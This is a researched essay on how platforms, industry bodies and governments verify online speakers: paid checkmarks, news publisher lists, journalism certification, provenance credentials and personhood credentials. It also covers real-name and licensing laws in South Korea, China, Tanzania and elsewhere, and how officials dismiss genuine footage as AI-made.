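Twitter introduced its checkmark in 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued over an account that impersonated him. Staff gave the mark free to well-known people and organizations after confirming their identity. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the same mark for $8 a month without asking for identification. Within days, a checkmarked account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Eli Lilly apologized, and its shares fell more than 4% the next day, though those of other insulin makers fell too. Twitter paused sales and later required buyers to confirm a phone number.

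Paid verification did not stop impostors. In May 2023, accounts with paid verification marks, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, spread a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that was probably AI-generated. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, but American share prices dipped for a few minutes.

An invented example shows why selling the mark had this effect. Suppose 1,000 accounts use the names of famous companies, and half of them are fake. If staff check documents and approve all the real accounts but only 1% of the fakes, 505 accounts have the mark and 99% of those are real. If anyone can buy the mark, and 60% of the real companies and 40% of the impostors do, only 60% of the marked accounts are real, which is little better than the 50% among all 1,000 accounts. Viewers who learned what the mark meant under the old rules still assume something close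 to 99%, which is why impostors buy it.

Even careful identity checks have a weakness, because the verification mark belongs to the account, which someone can steal. In July 2020, hackers took over verified Twitter accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Apple, and used them to collect more than $100,000 in a bitcoin scam.

X, formerly Twitter, sells subscribers a verification mark, places their replies higher and shares advertising revenue with some of them. A pseudonymous account can buy the mark. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the mark deceptive when anyone could buy it without a meaningful identity check. In 2023 Meta introduced a paid mark that requires government identification matching the profile, which makes impersonation harder but excludes pseudonyms.

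Bluesky, a smaller network, shares verification with organizations and users. Since 2025 it has let approved organizations such as The New York Times give verification marks to their own journalists. Users can also adopt a website address they control as their username, so a pseudonymous reporter with a known website can show that the account and the website belong together without giving Bluesky a name.

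### Lists of news publishers

Forgers also impersonate news organizations. In 2022, researchers exposed Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of newspapers including The Guardian and Der Spiegel. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, launched its *Origin Verified News Publishers List* in 2024 and names protection from impostors as one of the list's purposes.

At first, a publisher on IPTC's list signed the whole Content Credential with its own certificate. C2PA now reserves that signature for hardware and software, so IPTC recommends that the editing tool sign the credential and the publisher sign an identity assertion inside it. Checking software looks up the publisher's certificate on IPTC's list. According to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), the certificate costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year,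 but most of the expense is in building the signing into a newsroom's systems. In July 2026, IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for this method.

The first required entry on IPTC's *Verified News Publishers List application* is the name of a registered legal entity. IPTC gives approved publishers a credential that lasts one year. They must also get a certificate from an approved authority, of which IPTC listed five when it updated its *Verified News Publisher Certificate Policy* in November 2026. The policy rules out certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several customers, since listing one would make every customer a verified publisher.

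A publisher can lose its place if its details prove wrong, if somebody else uses its key, or if it asks to leave. IPTC's *Verified News Publisher Credential Policy* normally allows 30 days to fix a problem, but IPTC can act at once when safety is at stake. The policy does not list publishing false stories as grounds for removal. IPTC vouches only for the publisher's identity, and its *Media Provenance* page disclaims any judgment about whether the content is true.

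The early members were four public broadcasters (the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, and Germany's WDR and Deutsche Welle) and the news agency AFP. IPTC later added two more public broadcasters, France Télévisions and Ireland's RTÉ, and the Norwegian news agency NTB. A pseudonymous reporter can't join, but a listed outlet can publish the reporter's work under its own signature.

Being on the list brings little reach so far. IPTC says that most people don't see Content Credentials unless they install a browser extension. LinkedIn shows an icon on pictures that have them, but it strips the credential from the copy it displays, so a reader can't check that copy with another tool. The main reason to join now is to be ready. Kodera (2026), reporting on a broadcasters' summit in Tokyo in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, says the task has changed from exposing fakes to signing what is real, and recommends that broadcasters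 sign with the organization's identity.

### Certified journalism

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started in 2018, certifies how an outlet works as well as who runs it. Its standard, CEN's *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), covers ownership, sources of income, corrections, complaints, protection of sources and the labeling of automatically generated news. Outlets have to correct errors about as prominently as they made them.

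An outlet first answers 130 questions, which takes a couple of hours, and can publish its answers. It can then pay an outside auditor, or win a grant to cover the cost, and the audit takes one to three months. More than 2,400 outlets in 127 countries now take part, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative. Taking part is much easier than passing the audit. When the initiative had counted about 1,700 participants, only 75, or roughly 4%, had a certificate.

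Certification brings an outlet practical benefits. Microsoft's search engine Bing boosts certified sources, and certified members of the Journalism Trust Initiative can use YEP News, a European news service that translates articles and licenses them abroad. Donors can use the certificate to decide whom to fund. The initiative also mentions protection under the EU's Media Freedom Act, which requires very large platforms to give a recognized media outlet their reasons, and normally 24 hours to reply, before they suspend its content for breaking platform rules. An outlet must declare that it meets conditions such as editorial independence, and publish its legal name and contact details.

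The standard is more open to pseudonyms than the Act or IPTC's list. A single blogger counts as a media outlet, and anyone in danger may withhold an address or use a pseudonym if they explain why as fully as they can. But the outlet must otherwise name its legal entity and owners, and an auditor would presumably learn who the blogger is. The explanation could also endanger bloggers by making them easier to identify, for example if they write that they report on the police in a town of 4,000 people.

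### A name inside the file

An identity assertion can also serve someone other than a news organization. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025), it lets a person or organization prove control over a digital identity and state their role in making a file. The identity can be a social media account, a website, or a legal name that a service has checked against a passport. A reporter could therefore attach a pseudonym to a video, and the assertion would stay with the video when others reposted it, unless the platform stripped it.

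Platforms could use these names for ranking. IPTC recommends that they use credentials to distinguish verified publishers from sources of unknown origin, which would give moderators another signal. A ranking system that reads the assertion would probably give more weight to a passport check than to a pseudonymous account, because passport checks are harder to obtain in bulk. The World Privacy Forum notes that some C2PA users want creators' identities always attached to their work, but that not all creators want to be identified.

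### One person, one credential

A platform may only need to know that an account belongs to a real person and isn't one of 10,000 run by the same operator, not who that person is. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which the person can use on many websites, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link those uses.

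One way to build this starts with Amina proving to an issuer that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. Her phone creates a long secret number and gives the issuer only a fingerprint of it, which goes on a public list. When she joins a photo site, her phone computes a tag:

tag = H(secret, name of the site)

H is a hash function, as in the life log. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from some secret on the list, without revealing which one. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same tag and the site rejects it. Another site gets a different tag, and nobody without her secret can match the two.

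This tier suits a pseudonymous reporter best, but if the site allows only one account per person, she can't keep separate private and reporting accounts there, and she can't return if the site bans her. Allowing three tags per person would help. Someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts would then need credentials from 3,334 people and, at a hypothetical rent of $20 per person, would pay about $67,000.

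Enrollment is the hard part, because the issuer has to recognize people who come back for a second credential. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, does this by scanning irises. In 2024, data protection authorities in Spain and Portugal ordered it to stop collecting this data. A commenter on Malik's follow-up thought "proof of humanity" would become valuable but wanted a shared protocol that no single corporation controls. Even a perfect credential shows only that a human holds the account, and that person can still post a generated video.

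| Tier | How a speaker gets it | How a speaker loses it | What it changes | Open to a pseudonym? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's paid mark | Pays monthly and confirms a phone number | Stops paying or breaks the rules | A mark, higher replies, possible ad income | Yes |
| Meta's paid mark | Pays monthly and shows matching identification | Stops paying or breaks the rules | A mark and protection from impostors | No |
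| Bluesky's mark | Bluesky or an approved organization vouches | Whoever vouched withdraws it | A mark | Only if someone will vouch |
| News publishers' list | Registered organization that IPTC approves | Wrong details or a misused key | Recognition by checking software | Only through a listed outlet |
| Journalism certificate | Answers 130 questions and passes an audit | Presumably by failing a later audit | Search boost, funding, access to services | In principle, with reasons |
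| Identity assertion | Proves control of an identity | The certificate expires or the issuer revokes it | A name that travels with the file | Yes, using an account or website |
| Personhood credential | Enrolls once with an issuer | The issuer withdraws it | Shows that one human holds the account | Yes |

### The same video, posted twice

Suppose police fire on a crowd in a market. A local reporter films it and posts 40 seconds of video under a pseudonym she has used for three years. Her forty earlier reports all proved accurate. The next day, a broadcaster on IPTC's list examines her original file and questions her. It then publishes the same video after replacing the original credential with its own, a step IPTC calls "clean slate stamping".

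The two posts show identical pixels, but a validator finds a recognized publisher behind the broadcaster's copy. It finds nothing on the reporter's copy, or an unrecognized signer if she signed with her own key.

If the platform ranks by tier, the gap widens with every round of sharing. Suppose it first shows each post to 1,000 people, and every 100 viewers of the reporter's post lead to another 60. Her total audience is 1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or 2,500. If listed sources get a 50% boost, every 100 viewers of the broadcaster's post lead to another 90, and its total audience is 1,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 10,000, four times hers. If the police then complain that the video is too violent for the platform, the broadcaster may be entitled to a day's notice before removal, but the reporter probably isn't.

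Suppose the broadcaster's copy has the same 0.5% chance of being fake as the careful outlet's clips in the earlier example. For the reporter, a cautious rule for short records adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to her forty successes, which makes her chance of posting a fake 1 in 42, or 2.4%. A viewer who knows only that she has no mark will use the average for unmarked accounts. If that average is 30%, the viewer's estimate is about twelve times too high.

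The broadcaster deserves some advantage, since it checked the file and questioned the reporter. But a platform that knows her record and still ranks by tier is ignoring useful information. Mosseri's list also included better ranking for originality, which should favor the reporter's post because it came first. A platform would have to decide whether to favor the higher tier or the original post, or link the broadcaster's copy to hers and share the audience, if she wants the attention.

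Ranking sources by their record has its own weakness. Someone patient can post forty accurate but trivial reports and then use the reputation to spread one important lie. An established broadcaster has more to lose from doing that, which is a reason to treat it differently from a new account.

### What marks do to belief

Checkmarks seem to persuade people less than the impostor cases suggest. *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka et al., 2019) tested their effect on Twitter-style posts in two online studies with 748 and 2,041 participants. A mark on an unfamiliar account made no significant difference to whether people would share a post or act on it, and most participants understood that the mark confirmed identity, not accuracy. The study predates paid marks and modern image generators. Its results also fit the impostor cases quite well, because a mark on an account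 called Eli Lilly lets the impostor exploit the company's reputation, which an unknown account doesn't have.

The best recent evidence on signed news pictures is still the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, in which a full provenance panel raised trust in the outlet by half a point on a seven-point scale. The panel had a larger effect on ratings of the pictures themselves, raising clarity of origin by 2.01 points and credibility by 0.77 points.

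An outlet's existing reputation mattered much more than its provenance information. The amount of provenance accounted for about 2% of the variation in each participant's ratings of different outlets, and adding whether the outlet was trusted raised this to about 22%. Poorly trusted outlets started about one point behind and gained an extra 0.05 points for each step up in detail. On those figures, a poorly trusted outlet with the full panel still trailed a trusted outlet with no credential by roughly 0.4 points. Credentials may help a poorly trusted outlet catch up a little, but they won't change how people rank outlets.

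People may also overstate such effects. An earlier study on the BBC's website found that Content Credentials increased trust for 83% of participants, which sounds much larger than half a point. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that ratings people give after seeing an item can't show whether a label changed what they perceived or what they were willing to say.

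Warnings on content have similarly limited effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a probability sample of British adults. The half who saw an article with a label attributing it to AI thought it less accurate, but the label had little other effect. An explanation can do more than a bare label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better to a generated news image when the newsroom said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. Even so, readers trusted the newsroom less when it used generated images than when it used photographs.

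Viewers also doubt marks that are correct. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, one group saw only accurate labels, yet 67.3% believed they had spotted unlabeled AI images, and 48.9% thought some human-made pictures were labeled by mistake. Most participants expected people to lose trust in labels even if errors were rare. A platform with a verified tier must therefore both make its marks accurate and persuade people that they are, and every well-known case of impersonation makes that harder.

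### Who gains

The best argument for tiers is accountability. A certified outlet has an address, an editor and a complaints procedure, and someone it has wronged can take it to court. An anonymous account can disappear and return under another name the same day. If both are ranked equally, the anonymous account has an advantage, because it can publish faster and never has to correct anything.

Small outlets can also benefit from certification. The Journalism Trust Initiative's list of certified outlets includes Bianet in Turkey and KRIK in Serbia, two independent outlets far less known abroad than the BBC. A foreign search engine or donor can't easily judge years of reporting in Turkish or Serbian, but it can use an audit. A certificate may be the easiest way for such outlets to get their local reputation recognized abroad.

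A publisher's mark protects the publisher from impostors only if people become suspicious when the mark is missing. A fake BBC clip has no BBC signature, but neither does a genuine clip from the reporter in the market, so people who distrust unsigned news would distrust both. IPTC, an industry body, encourages this unraveling. It expects that "content without provenance information may increasingly be treated with suspicion", and hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to signal that content might be untrustworthy.

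A narrower rule would avoid much of the damage. Software could warn viewers only when a clip shows the logo of a publisher that signs its work but doesn't carry that publisher's signature. The warning would appear on the fake BBC clip but not on the reporter's. The software would need to recognize logos and have a list of which publishers sign their work, both of which seem feasible. The rule wouldn't help against forgers who invent an outlet, but a list of real publishers can't do much about them anyway.

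IPTC also quotes a stronger claim from the consultant Paul Reinitz: "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Reinitz suggests that creators prove their identity to a news organization, which then signs publicly. That works for reporters whom some organization is willing to represent. But Reinitz's claim is too broad, because the BBS credentials that Paquin favors let photographers prove they belong to a news network without showing which member they are. After someone has checked a photographer once, no one needs to be able to identify them.

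Critics also have reason to ask who sets the criteria. IPTC is a membership body of publishers, broadcasters and their suppliers. According to its credential policy, last updated in December 2024, it prioritized applications partly by how easily it could confirm the applicant's identity, which might be easier for its own members, and by whether its list already served the applicant's market. Any publisher can now register interest, but IPTC still approves each one. In a country where the state broadcaster joined the list early, a rule like the one about markets could leave its competitors waiting.

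The group that drafted the Journalism Trust Initiative's standard was broader. It included journalists' unions and press freedom groups alongside the BBC, AFP, Facebook, Google and even the Russian state broadcaster RT. The initiative still aims to do more than help good outlets. Its *Compliance Guide* describes a system "to help defund and deplatform disinformation". An advertiser or platform that takes this up will need a simple test, and the simplest is whether an outlet is certified. Most participants were not when the initiative counted 75 certified outlets.

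The requirement to be a legal entity is harder to meet than the cost. A certificate at $1,000 a year would take about 3% of the income of a one-person site that earns $30,000, which is difficult but possible, and grants can cover an audit. But IPTC's list accepts only organizations registered in a jurisdiction that the certificate authorities support, and governments run most of the registers. An outlet can meet every journalistic standard and still not qualify because its government refuses to register it or because its staff work from exile under false names.

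## When states require identity or a license to speak

A publisher that IPTC turns down can still publish, but some governments require registration to publish at all, or proof of identity to post. Many of these rules are older than convincing AI fakes, so they help test whether cheap fabrication leads states to demand identification. A rule from 2007, for example, must have had another cause. For newer rules, the best evidence is the reason officials gave and whether the rule could be used to identify someone who posts a fake.

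### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea began requiring identity checks on election forums in 2005, after rumors and defamation spread during the 2002 presidential race, and extended them to large websites in July 2007. According to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012), politicians of both parties supported the wider law to reduce libel, false rumors and abuse, which people blamed for a series of celebrity suicides.

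According to the Constitutional Court of Korea (2012), the law required websites to confirm users' identities before letting them post on a public message board, usually by having a credit-rating agency check their name and national registration number. Users could still post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterward. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $30,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

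The law seems to have reduced swearing on one political forum. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected about two million posts from a large portal where people used nicknames, and searched them for 34 swear words. The share of posts containing one fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it. Over the same weeks of 2006, the share had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. Swearing barely changed on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names.

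The evidence on participation is mixed. In the three weeks after the law took effect, the portal's forum received 388 posts a day, down from 462, but about as many people were posting. Six months later the forum was much busier than before the law, but that period included a presidential election. Cho and Kim concluded that the law had no lasting effect on participation. But of the people who had posted in the month before the law, only 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier, so some people apparently left and others replaced them. The paper is also unclear about who became more polite. Its grouped figures suggest that heavy users did, while its analysis of individuals suggests that people who had posted only once did.

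The Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). Cho and Kim's result may differ because their study covered one political forum and counted words from a fixed list, which careful users can avoid while being just as cruel.

The law caused problems its sponsors had not planned for. Websites held identity records that hackers wanted, and in 2011 a breach at the company behind two popular Korean sites exposed the details of about 35 million users. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) recounts that YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by switching off uploads for users who had chosen South Korea as their country. Korean users could still upload by choosing another country.

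In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. It accepted reducing abuse as a legitimate aim, but found that the police could usually trace an offender through an internet address, and that websites could remove illegal posts after a complaint. The law treated every user as a potential wrongdoer. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number couldn't post at all, and other users moved to foreign sites. The court also thought that people who weren't sure what was illegal would say nothing. Ten years later it upheld a similar rule for public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

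People may also become more cautious when others can see what they have written before, even if nobody learns their name. Naver, a large Korean portal, began showing users' past comments beside their nicknames. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (2022) compared activity before and after the change and found that it reduced commenting. This matters to pseudonymous reporters, whose credibility depends on readers being able to connect their posts to their earlier ones.

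### China, one layer at a time

China has added identity requirements in stages since 2012. Its main microblogging site, Sina Weibo, began enforcing registration on March 16 of that year. Users had to supply an identity number or something linked to one, such as a mobile phone number, but they could keep a nickname. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* describes two motives for such rules: encouraging people to speak responsibly and silencing dissent.

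Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, followed 166,725 users who had posted in the 99 days before the rule took effect. In the next 99 days, 34% of them posted nothing. Total activity dipped for about a month, but this could have been chance. The politician Bo Xilai had also fallen from power the day before the rule took effect, which probably led to extra censorship. Users who gave a mainland address had about twice the odds of going silent as those who gave Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macao or "other", where the rule did not apply.

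The researchers then paired 3,000 users who went silent with 3,000 similar users who didn't, and compared what they had written before the rule. Those who went silent had more often used terms such as "democracy", "National People's Congress" and "Cultural Revolution". This suggests registration mostly silenced people who wrote about politics, which a count of total posts would miss. But the silent group had also used "Valentine's Day" and "Women's Day" more often, so part of the difference may be that these people happened to be active in February and March.

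In April 2022 Weibo also began showing every user's province, or country for those abroad, next to their posts. Officials said this would curb misinformation and foreign interference. Yang and Xu were already recording comments on 165 government and media accounts every five minutes, often enough to catch many before censors deleted them. Because the change came without warning, their paper, *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism* (2025), could compare comments from the days just before and after it.

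Overseas users kept commenting. Their comments on international stories rose briefly from 0.41 to 0.78 per post and then returned to normal. On posts that mentioned a Chinese province, domestic users' comments among the most prominent replies fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, and critical comments fell most. The decline was mainly among people from other provinces, while locals soon began commenting again. Yang and Xu argue that fear of the state would have silenced locals instead, because local officials could punish them more easily. They found a sharp increase in replies insulting people for their home province, which gave outsiders a reason to stay away. The data cover only the most visible comments in the first days, so people may have adapted later.

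China also requires some speakers to show qualifications. Article 13 of a June 2022 code of conduct for livestreamers requires "relevant professional qualifications" for subjects that demand expertise, and requires platforms to check and record them. In late 2025 many news outlets misreported this as a new rule that influencers must hold a degree to discuss medicine, law, finance or education. NDTV's *No Degree?* said that platforms had to check these credentials before content went live. Annie Lab's *No new Chinese law on influencers; livestream regulations took effect in 2022* (2025) found no such law in Chinese legislative records.

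The code does not require a degree, and it punishes repeat offenders with bans and blacklists, not the fines some outlets reported. It is stricter on some platforms than others. WeChat often accepts professional certificates, but anyone registering there as a doctor or nurse must work at a hospital in China's highest tier. A doctor at a village clinic can't use that label, however accurate the advice. *China cracks down on influencers* (Gordon, 2022) reported the code months before ChatGPT came out, so the later flood of AI content can't have prompted it. Fake experts were already selling bad advice without AI. In October 2025 Beijing's internet regulator told platforms to block accounts that impersonated lawyers, doctors and financial experts, and AI presumably makes such impersonation easier.

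In October 2023 China's large platforms announced that popular accounts, those with 500,000 followers according to Baptista's *China implements real-name policy for influencers, sparking concerns about privacy and anonymity* (2023), would display their owners' legal names. Global Times' *Social media influencers voluntarily disclose real names, concerns remain* (2023) reports that Weibo began with accounts of more than a million followers that covered social issues, the military, finance, law or health. Weibo said it would ask for consent, but users who declined would lose some benefits. Several platforms had repeatedly raised concerns with the authorities, according to messages cited in the South China Morning Post's *Crackdown on anonymous Chinese social media accounts heightens concerns over privacy*.

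This works like the unraveling that Peppet described, except that the state set it up in advance by penalizing silence. Some people preferred to leave. A writer known as Tu Pao Ding, who had two million followers, said she would leave Weibo, according to a Rest of World article quoted on downes.ca. An anonymous rapper known for patriotic songs deleted his account, according to Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023), so the rule didn't only worry dissidents. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left.

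The newest layer is China's national online identity service, which formally began in July 2025. People who enroll receive an "internet number" made of letters and digits, and a certificate that carries it, which they can use wherever the law already requires a website to check identity. The Ministry of Public Security's rules for the service, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), make enrollment voluntary. Platforms that join may not normally ask people who use the number for further identity details, and must treat them and people who verify their identity another way equally. By default, the platform learns only that the check succeeded.

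On paper this protects users better than the Korean law did, because a website that never receives the registration number can't leak it. But the state's service answers the website's request, so it could learn which sites a person has joined, information that was previously spread across many companies. The rules limit what the service may do with such data, except where another law provides otherwise. Six million people had activated an online identity by May 2025, before the rules took effect, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). That is under 1% of China's internet users, so someone who declined would attract little notice.

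The official text cites laws on cybersecurity, personal data, telecom fraud and the protection of minors. It does not mention AI.

How much enforcement the Chinese state needs also depends on users' attitudes. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 526 Weibo users. Those who considered self-censorship more necessary reported that it had a greater effect on their mood and desire to speak, and those who reported a greater effect supported censorship more. A single survey can't show which attitude came first, but it suggests that people who have learned to hold back may not object when others have to do the same.

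### Tanzania's license for bloggers

In March 2018, Tanzania adopted regulations that required a license to publish online, covering bloggers, forum hosts and people who streamed radio or television. Blog owners had to pay $484 at the start and $440 a year, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2018). ITWeb Africa's *Concern grows as Tanzania intensifies control over internet* reported that they also had to name their shareholders, estimate their investment and show that they had paid their taxes. The regulator said it wanted to deal with hate speech, pornography and online bullying.

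In Tanzania, anyone who published without a license after June 15 risked a fine of at least five million shillings (more than $2,000), at least a year in prison, or both. Jamii Forums, the country's most popular independent site for news and user comments, shut itself down before the deadline along with scores of blogs, according to Global Voices' *Leading independent websites go dark as Tanzania's blogger tax deadline approaches* (2018). In *Tanzania* (2018), the press freedom group ARTICLE 19 criticized the regulations for their overly broad content bans and confusing registration requirements.

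Tanzania's fee for bloggers is in the same range as the price of the certificate that IPTC's listed publishers buy. But a Tanzanian blogger who couldn't pay had to stop publishing or risk prison, while an IPTC applicant who can't pay only goes without a mark. Pseudonymous reporters were even worse off, because applying meant telling the government who they were. Cheap fabrication was not a reason for the rule, which came out before most Tanzanians could have seen a deepfake.

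### Children, not fakes, drive most checks in democracies

In democracies, the laws that already make people prove something about themselves online mostly aim to protect children. The US Supreme Court put such laws on firmer legal ground in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) predicts that governments will try similar checks on other attributes and that courts will judge them by the same moderate standard the Court applied in *Paxton*. In October 2026, two federal appeals courts allowed Florida and Georgia to enforce age limits on social media (Mullin 2026, *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*).

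Starting in January 2027, a narrower rule in New York and California will require platforms to confirm that users are adults before showing them an algorithmic feed or sending them late-night notifications. New York's attorney general linked both features to depression, anxiety and sleep problems in children, according to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026). New Yorkers who don't confirm their age can still use the platform, but they will see only accounts they follow or select, in a fixed order.

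This rule checks viewers' ages, but it also affects speakers. A pseudonymous reporter in New York can keep posting without proving her age. But when she films police firing on a crowd, the platform can't recommend her clip to strangers who haven't confirmed their age. They will see it only if they look for it or someone they follow shares it. Established outlets lose less because they already have many followers.

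*紐約與加州的社群平台年齡確認規則與資料保管* (2026) reports that New York requires platforms to delete evidence of a user's age, or remove identifying information from it, after using it. Platforms must keep a record of the date, method and result of each check for five years. A platform that accepts government documents must usually offer another method too, unless it uses a zero-knowledge proof of age. The paper also reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects because it fears that companies will leak the records or track people's locations more closely to catch those who pretend to live elsewhere.

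Scanned identity documents can leak. In September 2026 a seller on the dark web claimed to have more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses, apparently from IDScan, a company that scans documents for car rental firms and cannabis shops. The breach was unrelated to social media, but a journalist who investigated it found more than twenty identity-checking companies that often kept scans by default.

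In Greece, age checks for children could help bring in identity checks for everyone. The government plans to ban children under 15 from social media from January 2027, according to JURIST's *Greece prime minister announces plan to ban social media for children* (2026). Platforms can't enforce that without checking adults too. In April 2026 the government also advanced a plan to link every social media account to a real person, aiming to curb abuse and misinformation before the 2027 elections, according to The Online Citizen's *Greece advances plan to link social media accounts to real identities* (2026). Users could still display a pseudonym, according to Tech Newsday's *Greece pushes plan to end anonymous social media accounts* (2026). The plan is similar to the Korean law of 2007. The digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, blamed anonymity mainly for "toxicity" and character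 assassination, which people have complained about since the first internet forums.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had proposed something similar in January 2025, which would tie accounts to the EU's planned digital identity wallet, according to ID Tech Wire's *Spain’s PM Proposes Mandatory Digital ID for Social Media Users at Davos*. An EU-wide rule of this kind would be harder to evade than Korea's, which users could avoid by switching YouTube's country setting.

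In July 2026, the Australian state of Victoria proposed a more limited power that would let a tribunal order a platform to identify an anonymous user accused of vilification (Stan, 2026, *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*). This is closer to the Korean court's preference for pursuing offenders after the fact. But it helps only if the platform has useful records, and a reporter accused of vilifying a powerful person might have to rely on the tribunal to tell criticism from abuse.

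Bots and fraud are another reason to check accounts, and generative AI makes both cheaper. But personhood credentials could limit bots without requiring users' names, so a government that demands legal names to limit bots asks for more than it needs.

### Laws written against deepfakes

The main recent deepfake laws in democracies do not require speakers to identify themselves, as we would expect if fabrication were driving states toward compulsory identification. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't require the person posting to prove their identity, but the victim, or someone acting for them, must sign the request and give contact details, so here too the extra burden of proof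 falls on the person harmed by the fake.

Denmark's draft law would instead extend copyright-style protection to people's likenesses. It was open for comment until February 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, which reports that some experts would prefer better enforcement of existing law. The right would let people object to fakes of themselves without requiring everyone who posts to register. Other laws require AI-made media to carry marks that identify the tool or the file, but not necessarily the speaker.

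China is the exception. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for media that AI has made or altered, took effect in January 2023. Companies that offer tools for making such media must verify users' real identities before letting them publish with those tools. The rules accepted the national online identity service as one way to do this, more than two years before a 2025 regulation formally set up the service. That regulation doesn't mention AI, but regulators already had deepfakes in mind as one use for the service. China already had identity checks, and fabrication led it to extend them to a new kind of tool.

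| Rule | Main reason officials gave | Who learns the speaker's identity | Part played by cheap fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2007–2012 | Abuse, libel and rumors | Websites and, on request, investigators | None |
| Weibo registration, 2012 | Responsible speech | Weibo and the government | None |
| Tanzania's license, 2018 | Hate speech, pornography, bullying | The government | None |
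| Weibo locations, 2022 | Misinformation and foreign interference | Everyone, but only the province or country | Little, if any |
| China's deep synthesis rules, 2023 | Misuse of AI-made media | The company that offers the tool | Direct cause |
| China's display of names, 2023 | Regulating influential accounts | Everyone | At most a further justification |
| China's online identity, 2025 | Fraud, minors, data protection | The state's service | A further use |
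| New York and California, 2027 | Children's mental health | Whoever checks the age, depending on the method | None |
| Greece's plan, 2026 | Abuse and misinformation | Not yet settled | A further justification |

The table also shows why real-name rules are a poor answer to fabrication. Suppose 100,000 people post about politics on a platform, and 50 of them post fakes. A real-name rule that stops 30 of the forgers and 2% of everyone else would remove about 2,000 honest people, and the Weibo studies suggest that these would include many of the critics. The other 20 forgers might use stolen identities or post from abroad, and their fakes would now come from verified accounts.

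### When officials call footage fake

Officials can use the possibility of fabrication to dismiss real evidence without passing any law. In September 2025 a reporter asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already confirmed that it was real and showed a contractor at work. He joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. The White House video was trivial, but witnesses in Tanzania faced the same claim of AI fabrication after an election in which people died.

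Protests began in Tanzania on October 29, 2025, the day of a general election. The government had barred or arrested its leading opponents. Security forces shot at protesters. The government imposed a near-total internet blackout for almost a week and threatened to jail anyone who shared videos of the protests, according to the BBC's *How Tanzania police crushed election protests with lethal force*. The threat covered true videos as well as false ones, since officials said sharing them could cause unrest.

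When the blackout ended, investigators began checking what people had saved. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, independently established where and when each clip was filmed, and also verified footage of protesters damaging buildings (CIR, 2026). It analyzed 185 images and videos and confirmed that security forces and armed men in plain clothes had repeatedly used live ammunition, according to The Standard's *Execution-style killings in Tanzania election crackdown*. It also identified possible mass graves in satellite images.

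Tanzania's government called the investigation CNN published on November 21 slanderous, according to Chatham House's *Tanzania’s election violence* (2025). Over about two weeks, Piga Firimbi's *How disinformation was used to target protesters, activists and journalists in Tanzania* counted up to 30 hashtags and keywords that blamed protesters for the violence or called reports of the killings fake or foreign-funded.

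In April 2026, a presidential commission on Tanzania's election violence reported 518 deaths, a figure its chair called incomplete, and found that some images were authentic while others "had been manipulated, using AI", according to Africanews' *Tanzania opposition rejects commission report into election violence* (2026). The chair also said that reports of mass graves could not be substantiated. The commission had reviewed 450 still images and 880 video clips, according to The Citizen's *Commission identifies five root causes of Oct 29 election violence*. The Citizen's *Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate* reported that a commissioner later said some pictures came from Kenya or Gaza, and that people had used AI on others to enlarge crowds or change backgrounds.

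The commission was right that fakes were circulating. One fact-check, republished by allAfrica, found that someone had made a protest clip by using AI to animate a Reuters photo of a riot policeman walking past a damaged campaign poster. The commission also accepted that some of the footage was genuine, a concession missing from the hashtags.

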